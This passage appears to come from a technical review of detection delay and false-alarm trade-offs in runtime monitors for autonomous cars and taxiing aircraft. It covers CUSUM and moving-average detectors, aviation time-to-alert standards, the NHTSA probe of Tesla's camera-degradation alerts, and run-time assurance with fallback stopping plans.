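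The same trade-off applies to a monitor that averages anomaly scores. Suppose it must detect a one-standard-deviation shift, and the engineer sets the threshold at the mean score expected when every frame in the window has shifted. With a deadline of 25 frames, about one normal window in 3.5 million crosses the threshold. With 10 frames, or half a second, about one in 1,300 does, which gives roughly one false alarm a minute. With 5 frames, there is one every four seconds. These figures assume independent frames, so a monitor using a real camera, whose frames are correlated, would do worse. Using such short windows is tolerable only if the vehicle spends little time close to danger.

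On the test car, an attack added 2.5 metres a second to the speed reading. The adaptive detector raised an alarm at the first step after the attack, while a detector with a fixed 30-step window raised one only once the speed was unsafe. The attack was abrupt and large, which is the easiest kind to detect with a short window.

### Adapting CUSUM, and deadlines learned from data

Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, adjust a CUSUM instead of a window. Their total is

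$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - \lambda),$$

where $r_t$ is the residual and $\lambda$ is called the drift. A small drift makes the total climb quickly and causes more false alarms. Before deployment, developers measure the delay for each drift and store the results in a table. During operation, the detector looks up a drift whose delay fits the current deadline.

They tested this on about 2.5 hours of recordings from a passenger car, sampled at 20 Hz. A neural network predicted the readings, and simulated attacks altered them for 10 seconds at a time:

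| Attack | Delay with a drift of 0.2 | Delay with a drift of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed amount | 0.30 s | 1.40 s |
| Replacing the reading with a fixed value | 1.31 s | 3.13 s |
| Changing the reading gradually | 1.57 s | 2.56 s |
| Alternating true and false readings | 0.30 s | 1.54 s |
| Delaying the readings by 10 seconds | 2.21 s | 2.76 s |
| Replaying old readings | 0.42 s | 4.63 s |

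Adjusting the drift changes the detection delay much more for some attacks than for others. For delayed readings, adjusting it over its full range gains only about half a second. The results for the gradual attack are also inconsistent. According to the paper's text, a drift of at most 0.25 meets a one-second deadline, but its table lists a delay of 1.57 seconds even at 0.2.

Akowuah and Kong calculate the deadline without a model of the car. They take the fastest change seen in each sensor's recordings and calculate when a reading that kept changing at that rate would become unsafe. A skid or an emergency stop may cause faster changes than anything in 2.5 hours of ordinary driving, so this may not be the worst case they describe. The printed formula also multiplies the change by the current reading, so a car at 100 km/h that can gain 10 km/h a second would reach 1,100 km/h after one second.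 They presumably meant to add the change to the reading.

*Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, a later version by Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong, forecasts the readings statistically and sets the deadline at the first unsafe forecast value. This takes little computation, but a forecast follows the most likely path, so the real deadline may come sooner. In the paper's example, an attack starts at 10 seconds and the deadline is at 16. The variable-window detector raises the alarm between about 11 and 16 seconds, depending on the window, and a fixed-window detector raises it at 17.5. The paper calls some of these times detection delays, but they appear to be clock times, which would make the actual delay 7.5 seconds with the fixed window and as little as about 1 second with a variable one.

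### Leaving time for the fallback

All three detectors use $H$, the moment when the system could become unsafe, as the deadline instead of $H - w$, so an alarm just before $H$ leaves no time for the fallback.

Xu, Chen and colleagues correct this in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*. At every step, their program estimates all the states the vehicle might be in, given that its sensor readings may be false. It checks whether some sequence of commands would bring the vehicle from any of those states back to normal operation without passing through an unsafe state. Recovery has to remain possible for the next three steps, or 0.12 seconds in their simulations. The detector uses the highest alarm threshold that satisfies this condition, and lowers it as the margin for recovery shrinks.

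They simulated a line of four vehicles, a car keeping its lane, and an aircraft controlling its pitch, each under three kinds of attack. Their detector kept the required margin up to the alarm in all 900 runs. A fixed-window detector lost the margin in 59 to 95 of every 100 runs, and a CUSUM detector lost it in 37 to 77. Their detector also had fewer false alarms than both in seven of the nine cases, because it raises its threshold when there is time to spare. Its false-alarm rates were still between 1.2% and 8.3%. If those are shares of control steps, the lowest rate means a false alarm about every three seconds.

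The guarantee leads to more false alarms when recovery is difficult. In the vehicle simulation, there were no false alarms with the least noise and the widest definition of normal operation. With four times the noise and half the width, the false-alarm rate was 53%. The detector then raised alarms mainly because recovery was about to become impossible, with little evidence of an attack. This behavior is similar to that of controllers that keep a fallback available at every step, whether or not a monitor has raised an alarm.

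In a test with a small car driving around a circular track at 0.3 metres a second, the new detector's alarm came early enough for the car to recover. With the fixed window, the alarm came while the car was still on the track, but the car hit an obstacle during the recovery. The check took 1 to 4 milliseconds of each 40-millisecond step, but it ran on a desktop computer, not on the car.

### Minimising missed deadlines instead of average delay

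Statisticians study the same problem under the name of transient change detection. The monitor has $d$ frames in which to raise an alarm, either because the shift ends then or because later alarms are useless. As *Infinite Factorial Linear Dynamical Systems for Transient Signal Detection* (2025) states it, the aim is to minimise the probability of missing the deadline for the worst possible onset, while the chance of a false alarm in any period of $m$ frames stays below a limit $\alpha$:

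$$\sup_{l}\; \mathbb{P}_\infty(l \le \tau < l + m) \le \alpha.$$

Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov, in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, one of several papers on the subject that Tajer and Heydari cite, began with a window-limited CUSUM whose thresholds could vary with the number of frames in the sum. The thresholds that minimised their bound on the probability of a miss turned it into a simpler test, the finite moving average. It adds up the evidence from the latest $d$ frames and raises an alarm when

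$$\sum_{t=n-d+1}^{n} Z_t \ge h.$$

A detector with a shorter average delay can still miss the deadline more often. A rough calculation shows this for a shift of one standard deviation, independent frames, a deadline of 40 frames and one false alarm in 10 hours. CUSUM has the shorter average delay, about 24 frames, but misses the deadline in about 6% of runs. The moving average typically takes about 28 frames and misses it in about 3%. CUSUM can raise an alarm after a short burst of strong evidence, and these early alarms lower its average delay without reducing the number of misses.

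The word "transient" does not always imply this aim. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (2017) studies changes that pass through temporary phases of unknown length, but it evaluates a monitor by its worst-case average delay.

The moving average requires the shifted distribution to be known. *Separating an Outlier from a Change* (2019) tests a fixed window of data without that requirement and proves bounds on both false alarms and misses. The adaptive window of Zhang and colleagues is in effect a moving average whose length changes with the deadline, so the statistical guarantees for a fixed window do not apply to it.

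### Time-to-alert in satellite navigation

Aviation has used this kind of requirement for decades. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) cites aircraft navigation as a field where standards specify a time-to-alert, a worst-case probability of missed detection and a worst-case probability of a false alarm over a given period. The time-to-alert is the longest permitted time between the navigation system going out of tolerance and the equipment warning the crew.

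The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the figures for satellite navigation in Annex 10 to its founding convention. They tighten as the aircraft gets closer to the ground:

| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Time-to-alert |
|---|---|---|
| En route over land | 3.7 km | 5 minutes |
| Terminal area | 1.85 km | 15 s |
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | 10 s |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 6 s |

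A Category I approach is the least demanding level of precision approach, which gives the pilot vertical as well as lateral guidance. The chance of an undetected error beyond the limit during a Category I approach must be at most 2 in 10 million. The chance that the service is interrupted, including by a false alarm, must be at most 8 in a million in any 15 seconds.

Time-to-alert in satellite navigation starts when the position error becomes too large. The equivalent starting point for a learned controller, and a useful one, is the first harmful error rather than the shift onset. An unusual signal that still gives a good position does not count. The limits also depend on the operation, so the maker of a monitor cannot choose a convenient one. However, satellite monitors can rely on redundant signals and on ground stations whose positions are known exactly, while a car's camera network has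 no comparable reference for most of its outputs.

### Computing time on small processors

The detector's computing time also uses up some of the time before the hazard. Yuhas and colleagues point out that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres if detection takes one second and 2.8 metres if it takes 100 milliseconds. They tuned two detectors for the small processors on toy-sized robot cars by shrinking the images, simplifying the colours and storing the network's numbers with fewer bits.

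This cut the response time of a β-VAE detector by 37.5% and kept 96.5% of its original AUROC. It cut the response time of an optical-flow detector by 51.2%, with almost no change in AUROC. The savings were hard to predict. Some half-precision networks ran more slowly than the originals on the graphics processor, and splitting the work across several processes did not help. Shrinking the images can also make a detector miss one kind of shift while it still detects another. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, the β-VAE detector still had an AUROC of 82% for changes in brightness but only 50%, no better than guessing, for rain.

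The original flow detector took 121 milliseconds per inference on a Raspberry Pi, or about 8 frames a second, so it needed tuning to keep up with any faster camera. But the β-VAE detector combined evidence from 20 frames, which take one second to capture at the intended frame rate, however fast the processor is.

These measurements also assumed that the processor was running nothing else. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, ran the detector on the same graphics processor as the obstacle-detection network. The two had to run one after the other, and the computer discarded any result that wasn't ready before the next image arrived. A more accurate detector could therefore make the car less safe by leaving the obstacle-detection network too little time.

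The researchers searched for a pair of networks that minimised a combined risk, in which failing to brake for an obstacle counted three times as much as braking for nothing. At four images a second, the obstacle network alone had a risk of 0.634. The best pair had a risk of 0.210, with the same average processor load and a smaller input image for the obstacle network. This is a reduction of about 67%; the paper reports 42.3%, which is the difference between the two risks. At three images a second, the best risk was 0.274, so having more time to process each image did not help. At five images a second, no pair worked on that hardware.

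At four images a second, the car at the start of this section gets only eight images in its 2.0 seconds. A CUSUM with one false alarm in 10 hours would need about 24 independent images, or 6 seconds, to detect a one-standard-deviation shift. Yuhas and Easwaran's system avoids this wait by braking as soon as either network flags a single image, and most of its remaining risk comes from unnecessary braking. Their risk figures treat successive images as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so after a missed detection, later images would help less than the calculation implies.

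## Detection delay in driving studies and on the road

Cai and Koutsoukos counted delays, false alarms and misses in the same 200 simulated episodes of a braking car. On average, their detectors raised the alarm 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.0 seconds) after the rain left the training range. They missed none of the 92 shifted episodes and raised at most two false alarms in the 108 normal ones.

### The two detectors

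Both detectors were trained on the same images as the distance network, and both rank each new score against the scores of another 2,040 images recorded under the same conditions. Comparing each new image directly with the training images would need no extra network, but a nearest-neighbour search took about 2 seconds per image, or 40 frame periods.

The first detector uses the variational autoencoder. It rebuilds each camera frame $N$ times, from random points in the compressed representation, and gets one p-value from each copy. It then combines the $N$ p-values into a martingale $M_t$ by the mixture of power bets described earlier. This martingale runs over copies of one frame and starts afresh with the next. Only a CUSUM carries evidence from frame to frame:

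$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln M_{t-1} - \delta),$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The constant $\delta$ pulls the total back towards zero on normal frames. Because the formula uses the previous frame's martingale, every alarm comes at least one frame late.

The second detector uses a one-class network, which scores each image by its distance from the centre of the normal images. This gives only one p-value per frame, so the detector multiplies the bets over the latest $N$ frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of the product passes a threshold.

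Some delay is built into these settings. If the lowest p-value is 1 in 2,040, the autoencoder detector with ten copies adds at most about 38 to its total per frame. With a threshold of 156, it can't raise an alarm before the sixth shifted frame. The one-class detector with a 20-frame window needs about seven such extreme frames. (The printed formula also allows a p-value of exactly zero, which would make the martingale infinite, so the program presumably sets a floor somewhere.)

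### What the 200 episodes show

Each episode starts with the car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 metres from a stopped car, with a rain level between 0 and 10. The rain level begins to rise at a random frame between 10 and 30, increases by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, and levels off at a random frame between 90 and 110. The simulation stops as soon as the detector raises an alarm.

Cai and Koutsoukos report two settings for each number of copies or frames. The table gives the average delay in frames, with the number of false alarms in 108 normal episodes in brackets:

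| Detector | $N$ | Faster setting | Slower setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 copies | 17.9 (2) | 19.8 (0) |
| Autoencoder | 10 copies | 18.7 (0) | 19.3 (0) |
| Autoencoder | 20 copies | 17.6 (2) | 18.5 (0) |
| One-class | 5 frames | 15.1 (2) | 20.9 (1) |
| One-class | 10 frames | 14.4 (1) | 17.8 (0) |
| One-class | 20 frames | 12.0 (1) | 13.3 (0) |

Extra copies hardly help. Going from 5 to 20, with no false alarms in either case, saves 1.4 frames (69 milliseconds) but adds 56 milliseconds of computing per frame, so the detector can't keep up with the camera. The extra copies average out some of the detector's own noise but add no evidence about the road.

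Lengthening the one-class detector's window from 10 camera frames to 20 helps much more, cutting the delay from 17.8 frames to 13.3, again with no false alarms.

The false-alarm counts cover only about 13 minutes of normal driving, if every episode lasts 7 seconds like the one shown. Zero false alarms in that time rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 14 an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 hours would take 30 hours without a false alarm, or more than 15,000 episodes. Even the limit of 14 an hour is a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds by a search and mention no separate test episodes.

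The same goes for misses. Zero in 92 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

The detectors caught the shift while it was still slight. The best setting that raised no false alarms had a delay of 13.3 frames. The rain can rise by at most 6.7 points in that time, so a typical alarm came with the rain below 27 on a scale that runs to 100. A sudden downpour would presumably have triggered the alarm sooner.

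### Whether the alarm left time to brake

The simulation stops at the alarm, so the study doesn't show whether the car could still have avoided the collision. The study's example of a normal stop allows a rough estimate. The car starts 97.56 metres from the obstacle at 26.9 metres a second and stops 7 seconds later, 1.98 metres short of it, which is close to a constant deceleration of 3.8 metres per second squared.

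We assume that the car brakes like this until the rain passes 20, and that the fallback then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The simulated rain doesn't make the road slippery. As before, we allow 0.1 seconds for computing and 0.3 seconds for the brakes.

The answer depends heavily on what the controller does in the meantime. In the harsher case, it stops braking at the onset and holds its speed. In the milder case, the network immediately overestimates the distance by 11 metres, roughly the largest error in the collision episode, and the controller brakes just hard enough to stop 2 metres short of the obstacle's estimated position.

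| Onset | Speed | Distance left | Frames available, harsher case | Frames available, milder case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 19.2 m/s | 51 m | 21 | 56 |
| 3 s | 15.4 m/s | 34 m | 17 | 41 |
| 4 s | 11.5 m/s | 21 m | 13 | 28 |
| 5 s | 7.7 m/s | 11 m | 11 | 19 |

In the milder case, the average alarm comes in time at every setting for any onset up to 4 seconds. In the harsher case, all twelve average alarms come in time for an onset at 2 seconds, though the slowest barely does. Only four come in time for an onset at 3 seconds.

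The milder case is probably more accurate, because the network's error grew gradually with the rain. But Cai and Koutsoukos report only averages, so the share of late alarms is unknown. They could have found out by making the simulated car brake hard at each alarm, instead of ending the episode, and counting the collisions.

### Painted lines

The second test in the 2020 study used a different controller, which turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands at 10 frames a second. The attacker painted two black lines on the road at a right-hand corner to lead the car off its path. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the detectors on 506 images without attacks and calibrated them on 127 more. They ran 105 attacks, varying the position and angle of the lines.

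The detectors flagged all 105 attacks, although only 69 led to a crash. The study does not resolve how to tell harmful attacks from harmless ones using images alone. A fallback that slowed the vehicle in all 105 cases would still be reasonable.

This test provides little evidence about delay, because Cai and Koutsoukos do not report the number of frames between the first sight of the lines and the alarm, or the time between the alarm and the crash. They also do not report the number of false alarms at corners without lines. They leave to future work the possibility that an attacker who knew about the detector could design lines to fool both it and the controller.

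### Saliency maps and recorded drives

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) extended the braking study with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects the network's output. Weighting the image by these maps should make the detectors ignore irrelevant oddities, such as the speed-limit sign that had raised the autoencoder's score.

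The maps reduced the effect of the sign in the episode shown, but their benefit is hard to see across all the normal episodes. Total false alarms across six settings fell from four to three for the autoencoder detector and rose from four to five for the one-class detector. The maps also delayed alarms by about 3 to 5 frames for the autoencoder and about one frame or less for the one-class network. Cai and Koutsoukos attribute the delay to the distance estimate, which stays accurate when the rain is only just past 20. That is a fair defence if the goal is to detect harmful shifts, but a monitor that responds only once a shift affects the output gives less warning.

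The extension also shows that the perfect detection record was sensitive to small changes in the settings. With a window of 10 frames, the one-class detector missed no shifted episodes at a threshold of 14, but missed one in 92 at a threshold of 15. Seven of the twelve additional settings, all tuned to give no false alarms, missed one or two episodes.

Cai and Koutsoukos also found that the autocorrelation of the scores fell below 0.1 at time scales above 9 frames, and they used this to justify a window of 10. The reasoning doesn't work, because a window longer than the correlation time still contains neighbouring frames that are strongly correlated. If the correlation falls by the same proportion with each frame, neighbouring scores have a correlation of nearly 0.8, and by the earlier formula each frame provides roughly an eighth as much evidence as an independent one.

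The most useful addition is a test on real driving, using Ford's recordings from a camera at 7 frames a second. A network was trained to estimate the car's change of heading on one cloudy drive along freeways, bridges and overpasses. The test used 50 normal and 50 shifted episodes, each 20 seconds long. The shifted episodes came from another drive, in sunshine on residential streets.

No setting produced a false alarm, and only one of the settings without saliency maps in the main comparison missed a shift. The average delay was 10.1 to 13.6 frames, no worse than in the simulator, but at 7 frames a second that is 1.4 to 1.9 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 20 to 27 metres in that time.

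This shift was much easier to detect than the simulated rain because both the weather and the kind of road changed, apparently from the first frame of each shifted episode. The delay is long because the detector waits for a certain number of frames, which arrive slowly. The 50 normal episodes total less than 17 minutes, so the false-alarm rate could still be about 11 an hour. The study also doesn't report which drive the normal episodes came from. If they came from the training drive, the test was even easier. The episodes were recordings, so alarms couldn't change what the car did. No hazard followed, so lead time couldn't be measured.

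### Identifying the cause of the shift

A fallback could be better targeted if the alarm also identified the cause. For example, the car might switch to radar if rain is on the camera. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) presents a β-VAE detector built to identify the cause.

Their β-VAE compresses each image into 30 variables, each described by a bell curve. They picked the five variables that responded most to changes in rain or brightness. An image's score is the average KL divergence between those five curves and a standard bell curve. A martingale over the latest 20 frames and a CUSUM turn the scores into an alarm. Two separate tests, one for rain and one for brightness, each track a single variable. If both stay low when the main detector raises an alarm, something else must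 have changed, as happened when the car entered an unfamiliar stretch of road.

The car drove in CARLA with a camera delivering 13 frames a second, and the shifts were abrupt. In one scene, the rain level jumped after 2 seconds from 40 to 60, above the training maximum of 50. The average delay across the four shifted scenes was 12.6 frames, or 0.97 seconds. One-class detectors took about 11 frames in the same scenes and ordinary autoencoders about 13, so identifying the cause had little effect on the delay.

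The car was moving at half a metre a second, so it covered less than half a metre before the average alarm. A car on a fast road would have covered more than 20 metres. Ramakrishna and colleagues place the start of the steering errors at the moment of the shift, so the network typically had nearly a second to steer wrongly before the alarm, which was harmless at such a low speed. The fallback was also ideal, because it switched to the simulator's own autopilot, which steers by the simulator's internal data instead of a camera.

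Choosing only five variables mattered a great deal for speed. With all 30, each frame took about 400 milliseconds, more than five frame periods. With five it took 74, just inside the period of 77. (The study swaps the usual definitions of precision and recall, but this doesn't affect its overall score of 97%, which treats the two alike.)

A preliminary test used real photographs from nuImages, a public collection with two images per second. The detector missed the first five of 70 shifted images, when its window still held mostly normal ones, and flagged the other 65. If the recording had no gaps, the delay was 2.5 seconds. The shifted images were abnormal because they lacked pedestrians or traffic, so a driver would probably have considered the alarm a nuisance.

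Side by side, the studies differ less in frames than in seconds:

| Test | Frames per second | Average delay | In seconds | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rain, autoencoder | 20 | 17.6–19.8 frames | 0.9–1.0 | 22–25 m |
| Simulated rain, one-class | 20 | 12.0–20.9 frames | 0.6–1.0 | 15–26 m |
| Simulated weather and roads, β-VAE | 13 | 12.6 frames | 1.0 | 24 m |
| Recorded Ford drives | 7 | 10.1–13.6 frames | 1.4–1.9 | 36–49 m |

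In the previous section's example of an obstacle 100 metres ahead, a car at this speed had 2.0 seconds for detection on a dry road and 0.5 seconds on a wet one. All these average delays fit within 2.0 seconds, the Ford result only narrowly, but none fit within 0.5 seconds. CODiT's near-zero delays would fit, but with about one false flag a second.

### Measuring backwards from the failure

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor called SelfOracle. It also scores camera images by how badly an autoencoder rebuilds them, but its developers judged it by whether it raised an alarm before the simulated car crashed or left the road. In the Udacity driving simulator, with unfamiliar conditions added to the scene, it predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead.

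Six seconds is ample time for automatic braking, but it is less than the 10 seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 generally allows a driver to take over. It was also the longest warning, and typical warnings were shorter. The remaining 23% of failures came without a usable prediction.

Lead time can't be interpreted without knowing how often the monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that raised alarms at random, once every four seconds on average, would also produce an alarm in the last six seconds before about 78% of failures. SelfOracle, by contrast, sets its threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate on normal driving.

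### Tesla's degradation detection

Evidence from public roads is scarcer and of a different kind. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility with "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) switched on. FSD is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software that is meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA's published summaries don't explain how this software works, so it may or may not resemble the detectors above, but it also has to detect the problem in time for the driver to respond.

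The first stage of the investigation, PE24031, began in October 2024 with four crashes. By the time it closed on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine, in which one person died and one was injured. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system didn't detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

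The summaries don't show how many alerts were absent, how many were late, or how late they were. For comparison, suppose an attentive driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. To stop from 25 metres per second, that driver needs the alert at least 3.1 seconds before the car would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update, had it been installed at the time, might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. The agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update, or to which cars. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also claimed that a new method it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. That would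 remove the shift instead of detecting it sooner.

These nine crashes are limited evidence about delay, because when an alert works there is no crash for NHTSA to investigate. They can't show how often the software warns drivers in time, and they don't include its false alarms. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented a consistent search for them. The cases do show that a production system can raise its alarm too late or not at all in ordinary conditions such as glare.

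NHTSA opened the next stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002), on the day it closed the first stage. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents. According to Just Auto, the agency has to complete this step before it can pursue a recall. NHTSA set out to determine whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond", which is close to the definition of a detection deadline.

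On 2 July 2026 NHTSA followed up by sending Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), its 24 parts include a demand for an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". A Chinese summary of that article, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), adds that the investigation covers a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. If that is right, the change is directly relevant to delay, because a driver who notices a silent warning two seconds after it appears loses as much time as if the software had issued it two seconds late.

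Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 5 August it asked for more time on some of the questions. NHTSA agreed the next day but kept the original deadline for the rest, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

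## Detection delay in aircraft taxiing and landing studies

Aircraft taxi much more slowly than cars drive on a motorway, so a monitor has more time to detect a shift. The taxiing studies in this section use TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system, or systems much like it. Boeing developed TaxiNet for a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A camera on the right wing faces forward along the runway. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's offset (its distance left or right of the centreline) and its heading (the angle between its nose and the centreline). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

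*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested an early version of the taxiing system in about 4,000 runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the time of day, clouds and rain. Each run lasted 30 seconds and started up to 8 metres from the centreline. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55% of runs and left the runway in 9%. Fremont and colleagues then repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The controller succeeded every time, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

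Most of the identified causes were ordinary. The network performed poorly in the dim light of early morning. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and caused errors. Where another runway crossed, the markings disappeared and the aircraft veered off. A monitor with a map could warn of the crossing before the camera reached it, without waiting for shifted frames. Retraining on more varied images cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6%, though the new network still handled the crossing poorly. At 30 seconds per run, 0.6% is one excursion in about 83 minutes of taxiing, although many starting positions were deliberately difficult.

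### From a wrong heading to the runway edge

In the simulations of Sinha and colleagues, the aircraft taxis at about 5 metres a second and has to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Suppose the heading estimate suddenly becomes wrong by an angle $\theta$, and the controller turns the aircraft until the estimate is zero. The aircraft now points $\theta$ away from the centreline and drifts sideways at $5\sin\theta$ metres a second. If the fallback brakes at 2 metres per second squared, an assumed value, it needs 6.25 metres to stop. From the centreline, the time left for detection is then

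$$d = \frac{6/\sin\theta - 6.25}{5} \text{ seconds.}$$

| Heading error | Time to the 6 m limit | Latest alarm for a stop within 6 m | Latest alarm for a stop within 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7° | 9.8 s | 8.6 s | 1.2 s |
| 15° | 4.6 s | 3.4 s | already too late |
| 30° | 2.4 s | 1.2 s | already too late |

These times leave out the turn, which would lengthen them slightly, and the computing time, which would reduce them slightly. They also assume that the offset estimate doesn't reflect the drift. If the estimate stays correct, the controller will steer back towards the centreline.

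A one-standard-deviation shift, the standard example, takes 27 independent frames, or 1.35 seconds, to detect. That is soon enough to keep the aircraft on the runway in the first two rows but slightly too late in the third. With strongly correlated frames, detection takes about 21 seconds, which is too long in every row. Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement is much harder to meet with an alarm, because the aircraft can violate it before the brakes take effect.

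### The 2020 run-time assurance demonstration

Run-time assurance adds monitors and a safe backup, both of which engineers can fully verify, to a component that they can't. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration on the taxiing task by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. The engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested taxiing at 4 p.m., while another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon.

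Three monitors estimate the aircraft's offset without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor looks for the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and its estimate can also reset the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate. It serves as a last resort, when both of the others are unavailable.

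A selector picks the monitor with the most reliable estimate at each moment. A contingency manager then compares both the aircraft's current offset and the offset at which it would stop if it braked now with set limits. It then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Because the manager uses the predicted stopping point, it allows for the time the fallback needs, unlike the sensor-attack detectors that treat the moment of danger as the deadline.

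SLOW also gives the monitors more time. By the formula above, an aircraft with a 15° heading error has 3.4 seconds for detection at 5 metres a second. At half that speed it has 8.6 seconds, because it drifts half as fast and needs a quarter of the distance to stop. Cofer adds that the network may improve its estimate in the extra time, and that the monitor's uncertainty may shrink, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

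A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, but its alarm does not stop the aircraft. The design uses this OOD check to decide when the aircraft can resume using the network after a temporary SLOW or HALT, and uses measured position to decide when the network has become dangerous. Using position avoids the wait for statistical evidence of a shift, but the position monitors react only once the aircraft is off course or heading that way.

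In Cofer's examples, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but he gives no delays or false-alarm rates. He also notes, as a possible weakness of the approach, that the monitors and the backup have to be easier to verify than the network. Taxiing suits the approach because GPS and inertial sensors can measure the aircraft's position, but these sensors can't measure a car's distance to the vehicle in front.

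### Keeping a stop available at every step

Sinha and colleagues studied an aircraft that has no independent position estimate. When its camera network fails, only the wheel-speed measurement remains trustworthy. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In each of 20 simulated runs, rain began after 20 seconds of clear weather. The network's estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

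The method first sets a bound on estimation error. The controller has to tolerate errors of up to 7° in heading and 1.3 metres in offset, and anything larger counts as a perception fault. A wider bound makes the aircraft taxi more cautiously, because the controller always has to allow for larger errors, while a narrower one leads to more stops.

Next they define a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the camera. For the aircraft, the set contains every state in which it is stopped on the runway. For a drone that has lost its vision, the set might contain any landed position away from a road. Formally, a simple policy that uses only the trustworthy measurements must keep the vehicle inside the set under any disturbance within known limits.

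The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. Here it makes two plans at every one-second step, one for normal taxiing and one for stopping. Let $\mathcal{R}_k$ be all the states that the aircraft could be in after $k$ steps of the stopping plan, given every permitted disturbance and estimation error. The plan has to satisfy

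$$\mathcal{R}_k \subseteq \mathcal{X} \;\text{ for } k = 0, \dots, T, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of states on the runway, $\mathcal{X}_R$ is the recovery set and the horizon $T$ is five seconds. Both plans must begin with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the aircraft is therefore already one step into a safe stop and only has to continue it. The controller made that plan before the alarm, from an estimate that was still within the bound.

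For nonlinear vehicles, computing $\mathcal{R}_k$ exactly is difficult, so Sinha and colleagues also give an approximation that checks a sample of possible disturbances and errors. The guarantee then depends on how well the sample represents the full range.

Two drone simulations show why a vehicle needs a fallback plan before the alarm. In the first, a drone is landing by camera when its vision fails after 1.5 seconds. A controller that never plans for this failure crashes, while one that keeps a fallback plan ready aborts the landing and flies away. In the second, a drone has to cross a road on which it must not land. The controller that plans ahead slows down before the road and crosses only once it has found a plan that could reach the far side without vision. A controller that looks for an emergency plan only after the failure has to land on the road. The controller that plans ahead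 had a perfect monitor, so the simulations provide no evidence about detection delay. They do show that even an instant alarm can be too late if the vehicle is already somewhere from which no fallback works.

### Calibrating the monitor on first faults

The safety proof permits no detection delay, since it requires an alarm no later than the first step with a perception fault. If the alarm came one step later, the controller could have a stopping plan that starts from a false position. This requirement is much stricter than the estimates in the table, which indicate that an aircraft with a 15° error could often still stop safely if the alarm came three seconds later.

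The monitor's score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error. To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues collect complete runs and keep one number from each run that had a fault, the score at the first faulty step. Call this collection $A$. During a new run, the monitor raises an alarm if

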